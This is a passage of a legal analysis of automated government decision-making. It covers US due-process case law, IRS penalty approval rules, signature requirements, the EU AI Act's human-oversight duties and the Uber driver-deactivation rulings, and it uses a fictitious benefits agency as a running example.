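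The dispute went back to the Supreme Court three more times. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court declared the rate order void because there had still been no full hearing. The Secretary then issued a new order for the same period, and the market agencies challenged that too. The trial court let them take the Secretary's testimony about how thoroughly he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his subordinates.

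In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this questioning was improper. It reasoned that courts and agencies are partners in administering justice and should respect each other's independence. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court left some exceptions, chiefly for cases where there was strong evidence of bad faith or where officials had not adequately explained their decision at the time.

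The 1941 ruling keeps the duty to consider the evidence but makes a breach very hard to prove. Suppose a hearing officer at the fictitious agency signs a decision that a program drafted, including its findings and reasons. The woman suspects that he never opened her file, but she normally cannot make him testify about it. In Australia, the court in *Pintarich* relied on a tax officer's evidence of what he had and had not decided. American claimants may do better with evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory, such as a log of how long the file was open, though a court may refuse to look beyond the agency's official record.

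The rule protects officials from harassment. If a Secretary had to defend how he read the record in every lawsuit, he would have little time left to read records. The rule's drawback is greater when software writes the findings. A well-reasoned decision used to be fair evidence that somebody had thought about the case, but a program can now write one without anyone doing so.

### What courts have ruled about algorithms

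In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court considered a challenge to a prison sentence. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge had seen a report with his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The scores classed him as high risk. The company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. Loomis argued that he could not check the scores for accuracy and that they described groups of offenders rather than him.

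The court upheld the sentence because the score was not what *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) calls the "determinative factor". The sentencing judge had given other reasons that supported the same result. For future cases, the court required written warnings about the program's limitations and barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

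*Loomis* comes closer than the other American cases to requiring a human decision. Under its reasoning, a sentence that simply followed the score would have violated due process. But this depends on a defendant's right to an individualized sentence, which an ordinary benefit claimant does not have. The protection can also be weak, because a judge who is strongly influenced by a score can satisfy the test by stating other reasons. In *SCHUFA*, by contrast, strong influence could be enough to bring a score under Article 22.

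The benefit cases concern what the authorities told people. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), adults with developmental disabilities challenged Idaho's use of a statistical tool that had reduced the budgets for their care. *Position* (Rane, 2025) describes the tool as an AI system, although it calculated the budgets in a spreadsheet. Its designers had only 733 data points after discarding more than half of the records, and the state estimated that the tool would give 15% of people too little. The court rejected the state's claim that the details were a trade secret. It found a breach of due process because the notices made it very hard for people to work out why their budgets had fallen, so they could not effectively challenge the cuts.

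Teachers in Houston brought a similar challenge to their school district's use of scores from a private company's software as grounds for dismissal. The software estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, but the company would not disclose enough for anyone to recalculate a score. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court allowed the due process claim to go to trial because teachers who could not check their scores could not show that the scores were wrong. The parties then settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

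Michigan's unemployment agency is the closest parallel to the fictitious agency. Ho and colleagues report that it used an automated system to accuse nearly 40,000 people of fraud, with an error rate of 93%. The people affected sued in federal and state courts.

In the federal case, the judges refused to let the claimants sue as a class, and only four remained. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that the agency's supervisors were immune from liability because they had not violated clearly established law. It reasoned that the program's internal finding of fraud "did not deprive a claimant of property". The loss came months or years later, after notices and a chance to appeal. Because the ruling was about immunity, the court did not declare the system lawful, but its reasoning suggests that due process may not apply at the point when software finds a debt. If so, the fictitious agency could let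 a machine make the finding as long as it gave the woman notice and a hearing before taking her tax refund.

In the state case, the lead claimant had lost a tax refund and part of his wages. Michigan's supreme court ruled in 2022 that people in his position could seek damages from the state for a breach of due process. Ho and colleagues read the outcome more broadly, as a finding that using an untested automated system violated the state constitution.

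Having people make the decisions does not guarantee due process either. In *Holmes v. Knodell* (2024), a federal court considered the case of Missouri's food assistance agency, which rejected applicants for missing an interview that was almost impossible to arrange because staff were overstretched. One office had a queue out of the door and a wait of more than two hours. The court ordered the agency to submit to monitoring while it improved.

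None of these rulings held that a human must make an administrative decision. Pasquale wrote in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) that, as far as he could tell, no court of last resort had addressed the question under due process. The more recent cases that Ho and colleagues discuss were decided on other grounds.

The rules for particular benefits require a human more directly. Federal law makes states use civil servants hired on merit to decide claims for unemployment benefit and food assistance. Ho and colleagues think these rules in effect reserve any real analysis of a claimant's facts for such staff, but they also describe the guidance as contradictory. They mention a possible loophole, since the food assistance statute regulates the "personnel" who certify claims, and software is not personnel. Congress is very unlikely to have intended to let states avoid the staffing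 rule by replacing staff with software, but states can argue for this reading until a court or agency rejects it.

### The argument over a right to a human decision

With no ruling on the point, scholars disagree about what due process should require. Pasquale makes the strongest claim for a human. He argues that, in all but the most trivial or routine cases, a human should judge the case, and the person affected should be able to present their side, receive an explanation and appeal. He is less concerned with accuracy than with what officials owe to the people they judge. In his view, someone who can take away a person's income should be able to understand what living without it is like. He also endorses an argument from the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who say that in a democracy those who judge others should be subject to the same kind of judgment, which a program cannot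 be.

*Goldberg* gives this view some support, since the majority spoke of dignity and insisted that the recipient appear before the official who would decide. Pasquale also cites the first *Morgan* ruling. But in *Mathews* the court gave dignity no separate weight and let the government stop a disabled man's income after an exchange of documents. Pasquale acknowledges that courts applying *Mathews* have often overlooked dignity. His exception for routine cases is also a problem, because subtracting one sum from another is routine, yet an unexpected debt of two months' benefit is not trivial to the woman who receives the notice. His argument is more convincing for the hearing, where someone must decide whether to believe her, than for the first notice.

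Danielle Citron, another law professor, focused on fixing automated systems in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She had found that programmers often changed the law by accident when they translated it into code; Colorado's benefit system contained more than 900 incorrect rules. She proposed that systems record the rules behind each decision, that agencies test their code and open it to inspection, and that hearing officers learn about automation bias and explain how much they relied on the computer. She also wanted people to make the decisions that require judgment under a flexible standard, a distinction similar to the one in Section 35a.

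Citron's proposals are the closest of these to the case law. The Idaho and Houston claimants succeeded, to the extent they did, because nobody could tell them how the software had reached its result. A record of the rules it applied would have shown them. Her distinction between rules and standards has less support, because American courts have not based permission to automate a decision on whether it involves discretion.

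Coglianese and Lai see no intrinsic legal barrier to replacing human decisions with automated ones. They argue that an automated system would probably pass the *Mathews* test "quite easily" if it made fewer errors and cost less, and that due process might eventually require agencies to use algorithms. They point out that people get tired, favour evidence that confirms their beliefs and treat similar cases differently. The outcome of an American disability claim, for instance, varies markedly with the official who handles it.

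This is largely right as an account of current doctrine, but less persuasive on the duty to give reasons. Coglianese and Lai think an agency can usually meet that duty by describing in general terms how its algorithm works and what data it uses. That may satisfy a court reviewing the agency's choice of technology, but it would not help the woman find the wrong month in her record. In *Goldberg* the court required a notice giving the reasons for ending the particular recipient's payments, and the Idaho notices failed because they did not let people see why their own budgets had changed.

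Rane draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. She argues that not even the developers of today's large models can say why a model produced a particular output, so agencies should not use such models for any decision to which due process applies. This is a serious objection to letting a language model decide disability claims, but it hardly applies to the systems in the decided cases. Idaho's tool was simple enough to explain, and Robodebt averaged income by dividing it by 26. In both cases the authorities had failed to explain or justify a calculation they could have written out on a page.

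Aziz Huq, a constitutional scholar, argues against a general right to have a human decide in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He accepts that machines can be inaccurate, biased and opaque, but argues that people can be too, and that human review of a machine's decision can add errors as well as remove them. He suggests that a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" might serve people better. This fits the concern in *Mathews* with typical cases. But even a well-calibrated system will sometimes rely on a false record, which the person affected needs a way to correct. If the fictitious agency halved its error rate, 200 people a week would still have to explain, to a person or a machine, that they do not owe the money.

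A universal right to a human could also slow down everyone's claim. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, describe a range of uses in unemployment insurance, from software that makes scanned forms readable to full automation of the decision. If claimants could opt out of all of them, agencies would have to run two systems side by side, which could delay payments. Martin and colleagues want safeguards to increase with the software's influence on the outcome. They also point out that human decisions can be poor, since nearly half of the food assistance refusals in 2022 involved a wrong decision by an official or lacked proper notice.

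Ho and colleagues go further and treat evaluation as part of due process. They argue that an agency cannot weigh the risk of error if it has never measured its errors, so adopting AI without an evaluation probably violates the Constitution. They want agencies to compare a new system with the staff it would replace, test high-risk systems most rigorously and keep checking after launch. They use the telephone helpline of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, to show that this is feasible. Congress's auditors began testing the helpline's answers in the 1970s and found about 87% of them correct. In 1989 the IRS tried software that guided staff through the questions to ask callers, and accuracy appeared to rise by 21%. The auditors then pointed out that nobody had checked whether staff were using the software properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused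 further funding until the IRS had done more testing.

The courts have not adopted this theory. The majority in *Mathews* said that "bare statistics" rarely give a satisfactory measure of fairness, and that courts should give substantial weight to officials' good-faith belief that their procedures are fair. Missouri's court-ordered monitoring comes closest to an evaluation duty in these cases, and it applied to an agency run by people. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the further objection that agencies seldom measure their own staff's accuracy and may drop useful software if only the software has to pass a test. They propose letting agencies measure staff and software at the same time, in small trials with safeguards for the people involved.

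Even so, their main point is hard to dismiss. The calculation for the fictitious agency was possible only because its error rates were invented. A real agency that claimed its software was accurate enough to need no human checks, or that its staff were careful enough to justify their cost, would need to decide a sample of cases both with and without human checks, then establish who actually owed the money.

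## What a signature or personal approval requires

A signature on an overpayment notice can prove that the notice came from the agency and show that a particular official intended it to go out in that form. It can also make that official answerable, because a superior or a court then knows whom to question if the notice is wrong. A signature may serve one of these purposes without serving the others. A letterhead and a printed name indicate where a letter came from, but not whether anyone read it. A supervisor's email in an internal file may show intention, although the recipient never sees it. The fifth check therefore has to establish what the signature is for, as well as whether the law requires one.

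### Germany: a name the computer may leave out

Section 37(3) of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires a written decision to identify the issuing authority and carry the signature or printed name of the authority's head, a deputy or another authorised person. Under subsection 5, written decisions issued with the help of automatic devices may omit both the signature and the name. Bavaria's procedure act, the *BayVwVfG*, has the same exception in Article 37(5), and the Social Code has a parallel one for benefit notices.

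According to teaching slides from Hochschule Schmalkalden (2024), a university of applied sciences, an automated decision can omit only the signature and name. The authority must still identify itself, and under Section 44 a written decision that does not identify the issuing authority is void. A missing signature on an ordinary notice is an error of form, which under Section 46 will rarely get the decision set aside. Section 37 therefore mainly serves to prove which authority issued a decision.

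This exception is some forty years older than Section 35a. The Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* (1976) dates the Act to 25 May 1976, when computers calculated and printed notices after officials had established the facts. During those forty years, a German notice could lawfully omit the official's name even though the Act did not generally permit full automation. Section 37(5) still does not allow a machine to make the decision, and an unsigned notice does not prove that a machine made it.

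The file is more likely than the notice to contain evidence of who intended a decision. Under Bavaria's general office rules, the *AGO*, authorised staff should normally sign final copies by hand, but documents produced by automated procedures are exempt. For drafts, the author and any colleagues who share responsibility must initial and date them. If the woman with the mistyped starting date wants to know who concluded that she owes money, those initials will help her more than the printed name on her notice. A fully automated decision leaves no draft for anyone to initial. Austrian law has been stricter. A ruling published by JUSLINE required both approval of the underlying decision and the approver's name on the written copy.

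### American tax penalties: approval by a supervisor

Under 26 U.S.C. 6751(b), reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 6751 Procedural requirements*, the IRS may not assess a penalty (formally record it as owed) unless the "immediate supervisor" of the person who first determined it, or a designated higher official, has "personally approved" it in writing.

Congress added this rule in 1998 because it worried that an agent might threaten an unjustified penalty to make a taxpayer settle a dispute over the tax itself. The Senate committee said in its report, quoted in proposed rules in the Federal Register, that the IRS should impose penalties only where appropriate and not use them as bargaining chips. The rule is thus meant to ensure that someone other than the agent who wants the settlement intends the penalty.

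The approval can be informal. The IRS's final regulations, *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), accept any writing, including an electronic one, if the circumstances show that the writer meant it as approval. They apply to penalties assessed from 23 December 2024. The IRS rejected commenters' requests for digital signatures with automatic time stamps, arguing that the statute does not require them and that extra formalities would help people escape penalties they deserved. It cited a 2008 appeals ruling that accepted a stamp in place of a handwritten signature.

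The regulations also allow a supervisor to approve a penalty late. In one example, the approval is lawful even though the taxpayer has already agreed to the penalty and signed the examination report, as long as the supervisor acts before the assessment. Approval at that point does little to prevent bargaining, because an agent could already have used the threat of a penalty to get the taxpayer to agree. The Tax Court has required approval before the IRS first formally communicates the penalty, but several appeals courts have found no such deadline in the statute. The IRS replied to its critics that none of them had given an example of bargaining and that no court had ever found one. This is weak evidence, because there is usually no court ruling when a taxpayer gives in and settles.

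In *Computer Sciences Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), the U.S. Tax Court considered how carefully a supervisor must review a penalty before approving it. The company had claimed a $651.2 million capital loss, which the IRS disallowed, adding a penalty of about $45.6 million. The agent's supervisor indicated his approval on four documents within two months. The company argued that he had never considered whether its tax treatment had a reasonable basis, because a worksheet directed the agent to skip that question.

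The court held that the statute requires only written approval, regardless of how much time or effort the supervisor spends or whether he gives reasons. A supervisor who signed without opening the file would meet this test. The ruling follows the text closely, but it leaves "personally" meaning little more than that the right person must express approval. The approval in this case was more than nominal, because the supervisor had met the company's representatives and taken notes of their argument before he approved the penalty for the third time.

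The rule has force because the IRS cannot assess a penalty without a supervisor's approval. In court cases against individuals, the IRS generally has to produce evidence of that approval. The approval also makes a supervisor identifiable, though the Tax Court will not examine how well he reviewed the penalty.

### *Walquist* and the reward for removing the person

The statute exempts several listed penalties and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Craig S. Walquist et ux. v. Commissioner* (2019), the U.S. Tax Court decided that these words cover a penalty that software determines without human review.

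A couple in Minnesota left $1,215 of unemployment benefit off their 2014 tax return and claimed an invented deduction of $87,648. An IRS program detected the mismatch, calculated that they owed $13,832 in tax and added a 20% penalty of $2,766. On 26 July 2017 it generated a letter inviting them to respond within 30 days. They did not respond, and on 30 August the program issued a formal notice of deficiency, although no examiner had reviewed the penalty.

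The court found that the exception plainly covered this penalty. The program had applied a fixed formula, and a penalty that no human has considered can hardly be used as a bargaining chip. Judge Lauber added that applying the rule would be absurd, because the IRS would have to identify a computer's immediate supervisor.

This is a convincing reading of the statute, but the case also shows a drawback of the exception. The program had ignored the income that the couple did report, so its figures were too high. The IRS reduced the tax to $12,220 and the penalty to $2,444, but only after the couple had gone to court. The couple mostly disputed whether American currency was lawful money, and nobody appeared for them at the trial, so the court settled the approval question without hearing a serious argument against the IRS.

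Later rulings have extended the exception. In a second case in 2019, the U.S. Tax Court applied it to a computer-generated penalty for a company's late return, which fits the reasoning in *Walquist* because a program can compare two dates. Parker Tax Publishing (2023), in *No Supervisory Approval Needed for Assessment of Penalties Under Sec. 6721(e)*, describes a 2023 ruling that is harder to defend, *Piper Trucking & Leasing v. Commissioner*. The penalty in that case was for failing to file wage forms in intentional disregard of the rules. Software can detect a missing form, but deciding whether the employer disregarded the rules intentionally requires a judgement about state of mind, and under the exception, no supervisor has to approve that judgement.

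The 2024 regulations build on *Walquist*. A penalty counts as automatically calculated, and is exempt from supervisory approval, if an IRS program generates the notice that proposes it. It loses the exemption if the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the underlying tax and an employee considers the response before the assessment. The general rule requires approval of every penalty, but in effect an automated penalty gets human review only if the taxpayer contests it. Replying to the notice is not enough. In one of the regulations' examples, a taxpayer replies only to ask for more time, and the penalty stays exempt.

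An agency can save many hours of supervisors' time by replacing clerks with software. Suppose the fictitious agency adds a penalty to each of its 10,000 weekly notices under a rule worded like the American one, and a supervisor needs two minutes to approve each penalty. If clerks propose the penalties, approval takes about 333 hours a week, the work of more than eight full-time supervisors. If software proposes them and 1,000 people object, approving those 1,000 penalties takes about 33 hours. Neither a clerk nor a supervisor has then looked at the penalties of the 9,000 people who did not object.

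One commenter on the regulations pointed out that the IRS could keep the exemption by ignoring a taxpayer's response, since the exemption ends only when an employee considers that response. The IRS answered that its policy is to give evidence full and fair consideration, and that its handling of correspondence was outside the scope of the regulations. It added that even if it did ignore a response, no individual would have determined the penalty, so there would be no supervisor to approve it. This logic is sound, but it confirms the commenter's point that the approval requirement does not apply when no person determines the penalty.

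Since the exception is in the statute, only Congress can remove it. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the IRS, has argued that penalties based on negligence should always require a supervisor's approval. This would restore human review for the penalties least suited to a formula, because negligence depends on how careful someone was.

The U.S. House and Senate have each passed a bill on the approval rule, but neither goes that far. The House's *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act* (2025) would require approval before the IRS sends any written communication about a penalty, and would define the immediate supervisor as the person the agent reports to. These changes would make bargaining harder, but the bill would not change the electronic exception.

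The Senate's Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act would slightly narrow the exception. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of the Chairman's Mark of the "Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act"* (2026) describes the version that went to committee in July. It would require a supervisor to approve any period during which the IRS bars someone from claiming certain tax credits, even if a computer calculated the period. Such a ban can cost a low-income family far more than a single penalty. The bill would also require the IRS to publish yearly data on all penalties and their final outcomes, which might show how often automated penalties are wrong.

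The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 30 September. It contains 65 reforms, according to *Senate passes Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act* (Cohn, 2026). Two days later, *IRS Reform Bill Clears Senate Without Objection, Waits For House* (Erb, 2026) reported that the House had not yet acted. *U.S. Senate Passes Bill With NPO Protection Provisions* (The NonProfit Times) called the bill's future this session dubious.

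### Work reserved for public employees

Some laws require no signature but specify what kind of employee must do the work. Under 7 U.S.C. 2020(e)(6), the state personnel who certify households for federal food assistance must be employed under merit-system standards, which protect civil servants from political hiring and pressure. The federal regulation, 7 C.F.R. 272.4, adds that these employees must conduct the required interviews. Volunteers and other outsiders may not interview or certify applicants, except in cases such as disaster relief.

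This rule is mainly about accountability. A merit-system employee works for the state, is subject to its discipline and does not earn more by refusing more claims. Following the rule does not prove that the employee thought about a particular case, and the statute's word "personnel" may leave a loophole for software, as Ho and colleagues noted. The interview requirement is harder to avoid, because a state could not easily claim that a chatbot's conversation with an applicant was an interview by a state employee.

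The federal budget act of July 2025 kept the staffing rule but changed states' incentives. Under the act, states' share of administrative costs rises from half to three-quarters in October 2026, which makes staff more expensive for them and software more attractive. From October 2027, states with high error rates must also pay part of the benefits themselves, so a state that saves on staff could lose those savings if its software makes mistakes.

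New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, signed in December 2024, originally required continuing "meaningful human review" when state agencies used automated systems for public assistance, or where the systems would materially affect people's rights or welfare. The reviewers had to understand the system's limits and have authority to change its decisions. On paper this was stronger than the American tax rule, because it described what the human had to be able to do.

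Amendments in early 2025 removed that general requirement. The act now mainly covers the disclosure of automated tools used in employment decisions, an inventory of the state's AI systems and the protection of public employees. An agency may not use AI to displace its employees or take over their current duties.

The employment clause could still keep a person in the process. If clerks at the fictitious agency now check every notice, the agency could not simply hand that work to a program. But the clause protects the clerks' work rather than the people who receive the notices. It does not require a clerk to check carefully, and it would not bring a person back into a step that software already performs. The woman with the wrong notice would probably struggle to enforce a provision written for the workforce.

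### Signing in bulk and signing in advance

Under the 2024 tax regulations, one email approving 300 penalties would probably be valid if it identified them, since no particular form is necessary and courts do not ask how long the supervisor took. Bulk approval like this may be careless, but the supervisor can still reject any penalty on the list. A supervisor who signs in advance has nothing to reject, and the signature does not meet the tax statute's requirement to approve a "determination" because no agent has made one yet.

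The signature on an American immigration arrest warrant matters because no judge checks the signing officer's conclusion before the arrest. Under 8 U.S.C. 1226, officers may arrest a person for removal proceedings on a warrant issued by an authorised immigration officer. Federal regulations list the officers who may issue these warrants. The officer who signs the standard form, I-200, declares that there is probable cause to believe that the named person is removable from the country. The signature has to show that one of the listed officers reached that conclusion about that person.

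The court record in *Castañon Nava v. Department of Homeland Security* describes immigration officers who carried blank warrant forms and filled them in at the scene. In October 2025, Judge Jeffrey Cummings in Chicago found that the government had broken a court-approved settlement restricting warrantless arrests. A form completed after officers have detained someone cannot have authorised the detention, even if every entry on it is correct.

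It is even worse for a supervisor to sign a form before anyone fills in the name. The signature is genuine and shows which office the form came from, but the supervisor has declared probable cause without having any particular person in mind. The officer who later writes in the name makes the decision that the regulations reserve for others. If the arrest is wrong, the supervisor can say that he never considered the person, and the officer can point to the supervisor's signature.

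The argument for pre-signed blank warrant forms is that they save time when officers unexpectedly meet someone they have grounds to arrest. But under 8 U.S.C. 1357, Congress already lets an officer arrest without a warrant if the person is likely to escape before the officer can obtain one. With a pre-signed form, the officer could avoid having to justify the belief that the person was likely to escape.

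The law can allow an official to sign a blank document. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court clerk must give a party a subpoena that is signed but otherwise blank, and the party fills it in. The clerk's signature confirms only that the subpoena comes from the court, not that the clerk has decided whether a particular witness should testify. The witness can ask a judge to cancel the subpoena before complying, whereas a person arrested on a blank warrant has no chance to challenge it before the arrest.

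### Letting a device write the signature

If the right official has made the decision, it matters much less who physically signs it. The US Constitution provides that if the President approves a bill "he shall sign it". In July 2005 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the President may do so by directing a subordinate to affix his signature, for example with an autopen, a machine that reproduces handwriting. The office relied on an old common-law principle that a person can sign a document by having someone else write their name. Barack Obama first signed a bill this way in 2011, when he was in France and surveillance powers were about to expire.

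Under the opinion, the President may delegate the act of signing but not the decision to sign. In 2025, Donald Trump ordered an inquiry into documents that an autopen had signed for Joe Biden. The use of the machine was therefore not in itself a legal defect, and the important question was whether Biden had made the decisions.

The office's opinion does not bind the courts, and it concerned one clause of the Constitution. Other laws may require a handwritten signature, or one that only the signer can produce. Where they do not, the director of the fictitious agency could, under the opinion's reasoning, let a printer put her signature on 10,000 notices if she, or officials lawfully acting for her, had decided the cases.

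She could not rely on the opinion if she had only told the printer to sign whatever the debt program produced. The notices would then be like the letter in *Pintarich*, which carried an official's name but did not record a decision. If the law reserves the decision for an official, the agency would need a clause like Australia's section 6A to make such notices valid. With that clause, the signature would prove only where a notice came from.

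## How to tell whether the official really decided

An official can hold the right office, sign every notice in person and still leave the outcome to the software. Most of the laws described so far require more than that, though it can satisfy the American rule on tax penalties.

### What regulators and courts look for

Data protection authorities have developed the most detailed tests. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises the 2018 European guidelines as requiring human intervention to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, this person should also consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a computer-generated profile without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office similarly expects reviewers to weigh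 a recommendation and consider other factors. The British Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

An investigator can use this guidance to check whether the official could change the result. Australia's aged care assessors could not change the result for ongoing home support, however well qualified they were. The investigator can also check whether the official had the competence to disagree, which includes knowing both the legal rule and the software's usual mistakes.

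It is easy to overlook whether the official had access to the underlying facts. An officer who compares the woman's overpayment notice with her wage record will find that they match, because both give 1 May as her starting date. To find the error, the officer has to ask her or look at something the program did not use, such as a message in which she ended her claim.

The investigator also needs to know how much time the official had and whether officials ever use their power to change a result. An agency can create power and competence on paper with a job description and a training course. Time, access and changed results are harder to fake because they leave traces in the computer system's logs.

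Whether the official really decided depends on how the process is set up as well as on the official. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes trivial monitoring from a single human action at the end of the process and from continuing interaction between the person and the system. Most sign-offs are single actions at the end, when the software has already chosen the facts and framed the question. The paper argues that British and EU law concentrates on set-ups that may not achieve the intended results, and that failures are often outside the human's control.

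### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires, and when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns several of these tests into design requirements. Providers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
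- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum time per case. An agency could train five officers, give each a working override button and then send them far more cases than they could examine. A court could still find such oversight ineffective, but it would have to do so without a set minimum to apply.

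The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, but the Act does not cover ordinary programs that only carry out rules written by people. If the fictitious agency's software only subtracts one sum from another, the Act probably does not cover it, and probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging either. It would cover a model that learned from past cases to predict who had been overpaid. Article 22 of the GDPR does not exclude ordinary rule-based programs.

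The duty has not yet taken effect for these uses. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 14 and 26. The Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt high-risk systems already in use. Until these duties apply, people in the EU have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

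In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price criticised the 2021 draft of the Act for splitting responsibility between those who build a system and those who use it. Providers had to design for oversight and users had to follow the instructions, so nobody was really responsible for how the person and the machine worked together. The final text gives users more duties, but the split remains. If the override button works but the agency's targets leave staff no time to press it, the provider has done its part, and the dispute is about what "support" the agency owed its staff.

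### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The most detailed court ruling on nominal human review concerns a private company, Uber. Four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, lost access to Uber's app after it accused them of fraud. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided their case together with two others, in which drivers wanted information from Uber and its competitor Ola.

Uber said that software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect signs of fraud, and that two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, internal protocols required these employees to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's output. On paper, then, the reviewers had the power to decide and a duty to consider more than the software's output.

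For three of the drivers, the court found that Uber had not shown that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the review team worked in Kraków, and that the court had no examples or figures for cases where the team spoke to a driver after the first warning and based its decision on that conversation. The lower court had accepted Uber's account of the reviews, according to Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers' lawyer.

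The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made it sufficiently plausible to the court that a person had really intervened. An interview can be a formality, so it does not prove that a person intervened in a meaningful way. But it was the only step in any of the four cases that could have given the reviewers facts the software did not have.

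The ruling also required Uber to prove that its employees had decided, and Uber lost when it could produce only a description of the procedure. Under Section 35a, by contrast, the German homeowner who suspects that an official copied a program's refusal of her garage exemption would have to prove it herself. If she can rely on the GDPR, the Dutch approach would let her ask the authority for its evidence.

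In the linked cases, the court found that assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating "fraud probability scores" were also automated decisions, according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The companies had to tell most of the drivers which factors the software took into account and how much weight each carried. But the court limited this right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) objects in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that an algorithm may be crucial even where a person formally decides, and prefers the broader reading of Austria's data protection authority. The objection is a good one, because on the Amsterdam court's reading a company that proves genuine human review does not have to explain the software that advised the reviewer.

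### The Dutch regulator's decision of 2026

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers automatically. The case began in 2020 with a complaint from a French human rights league on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice by the French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the case, the decision covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations.

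Unlike the Kraków judges, who doubted what the reviewers had done, the regulator here found that there were no reviewers whose work it could assess. Uber disputes this and will appeal. It says it never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

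Even by Uber's own account, software alone suspended some drivers, and a person became involved only if the suspension was to become permanent. The regulator treated the suspension as a decision in its own right because a suspended driver earns nothing. The woman in the example likewise has to pay rent while she waits for an official to review her file. If the regulator's decision is upheld on appeal, public authorities will find it hard to argue that stopping a benefit is only provisional until that review.

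### Override rates and minutes per case

Public systems seldom publish figures on how often officials change the software's results, but a few have become known.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the Panoptykon Foundation, found that they did so in 0.58% of cases. Their reasons for leaving it unchanged included lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal objected to its legal basis.

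Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers may override the score, but the Eticas Foundation's 2022 external audit found that they kept it in 95% of cases.

How long the official took is often more revealing. In spring 2025 the American government terminated the records of thousands of foreign students after running their names through a criminal database. According to an Associated Press report on a court hearing that April, one of these students was listed in a spreadsheet of 734. Within 24 hours of receiving it, an official replied, "Please terminate all in SEVIS", the database of student records. Even working for all 24 hours, someone would have had less than two minutes per student, too little to find out whether a database entry concerned a conviction or, as in this student's case, a dropped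 traffic charge.

The British Home Office's tool for sorting immigration cases shows how a system's design can influence how often officials reject its recommendations. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 show that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted it. Asking for reasons is sensible in itself, but this rule makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Crootof and colleagues describe a harsher version in American medicine, where many states require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing opioids. The company behind the algorithm insists that doctors remain free to disagree, but a doctor who overrules its score risks prosecution for overprescribing.

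A low override rate is a reason to investigate, but it cannot show on its own whether officials are deciding, because their software may make few errors. A high rate doesn't show that they are careful either, since they may be changing the wrong cases. The table illustrates this with the fictitious agency's 10,000 weekly notices. The last row assumes better software that makes 40 errors a week instead of 400.

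| Officers' behaviour | Notices changed | Override rate | Wrong notices still sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every error | 400 | 4% | 0 |
| Reject 400 notices at random | 400 | 4% | 384 |
| Find one error in ten | 40 | 0.4% | 360 |
| Find every error of better software | 40 | 0.4% | 0 |

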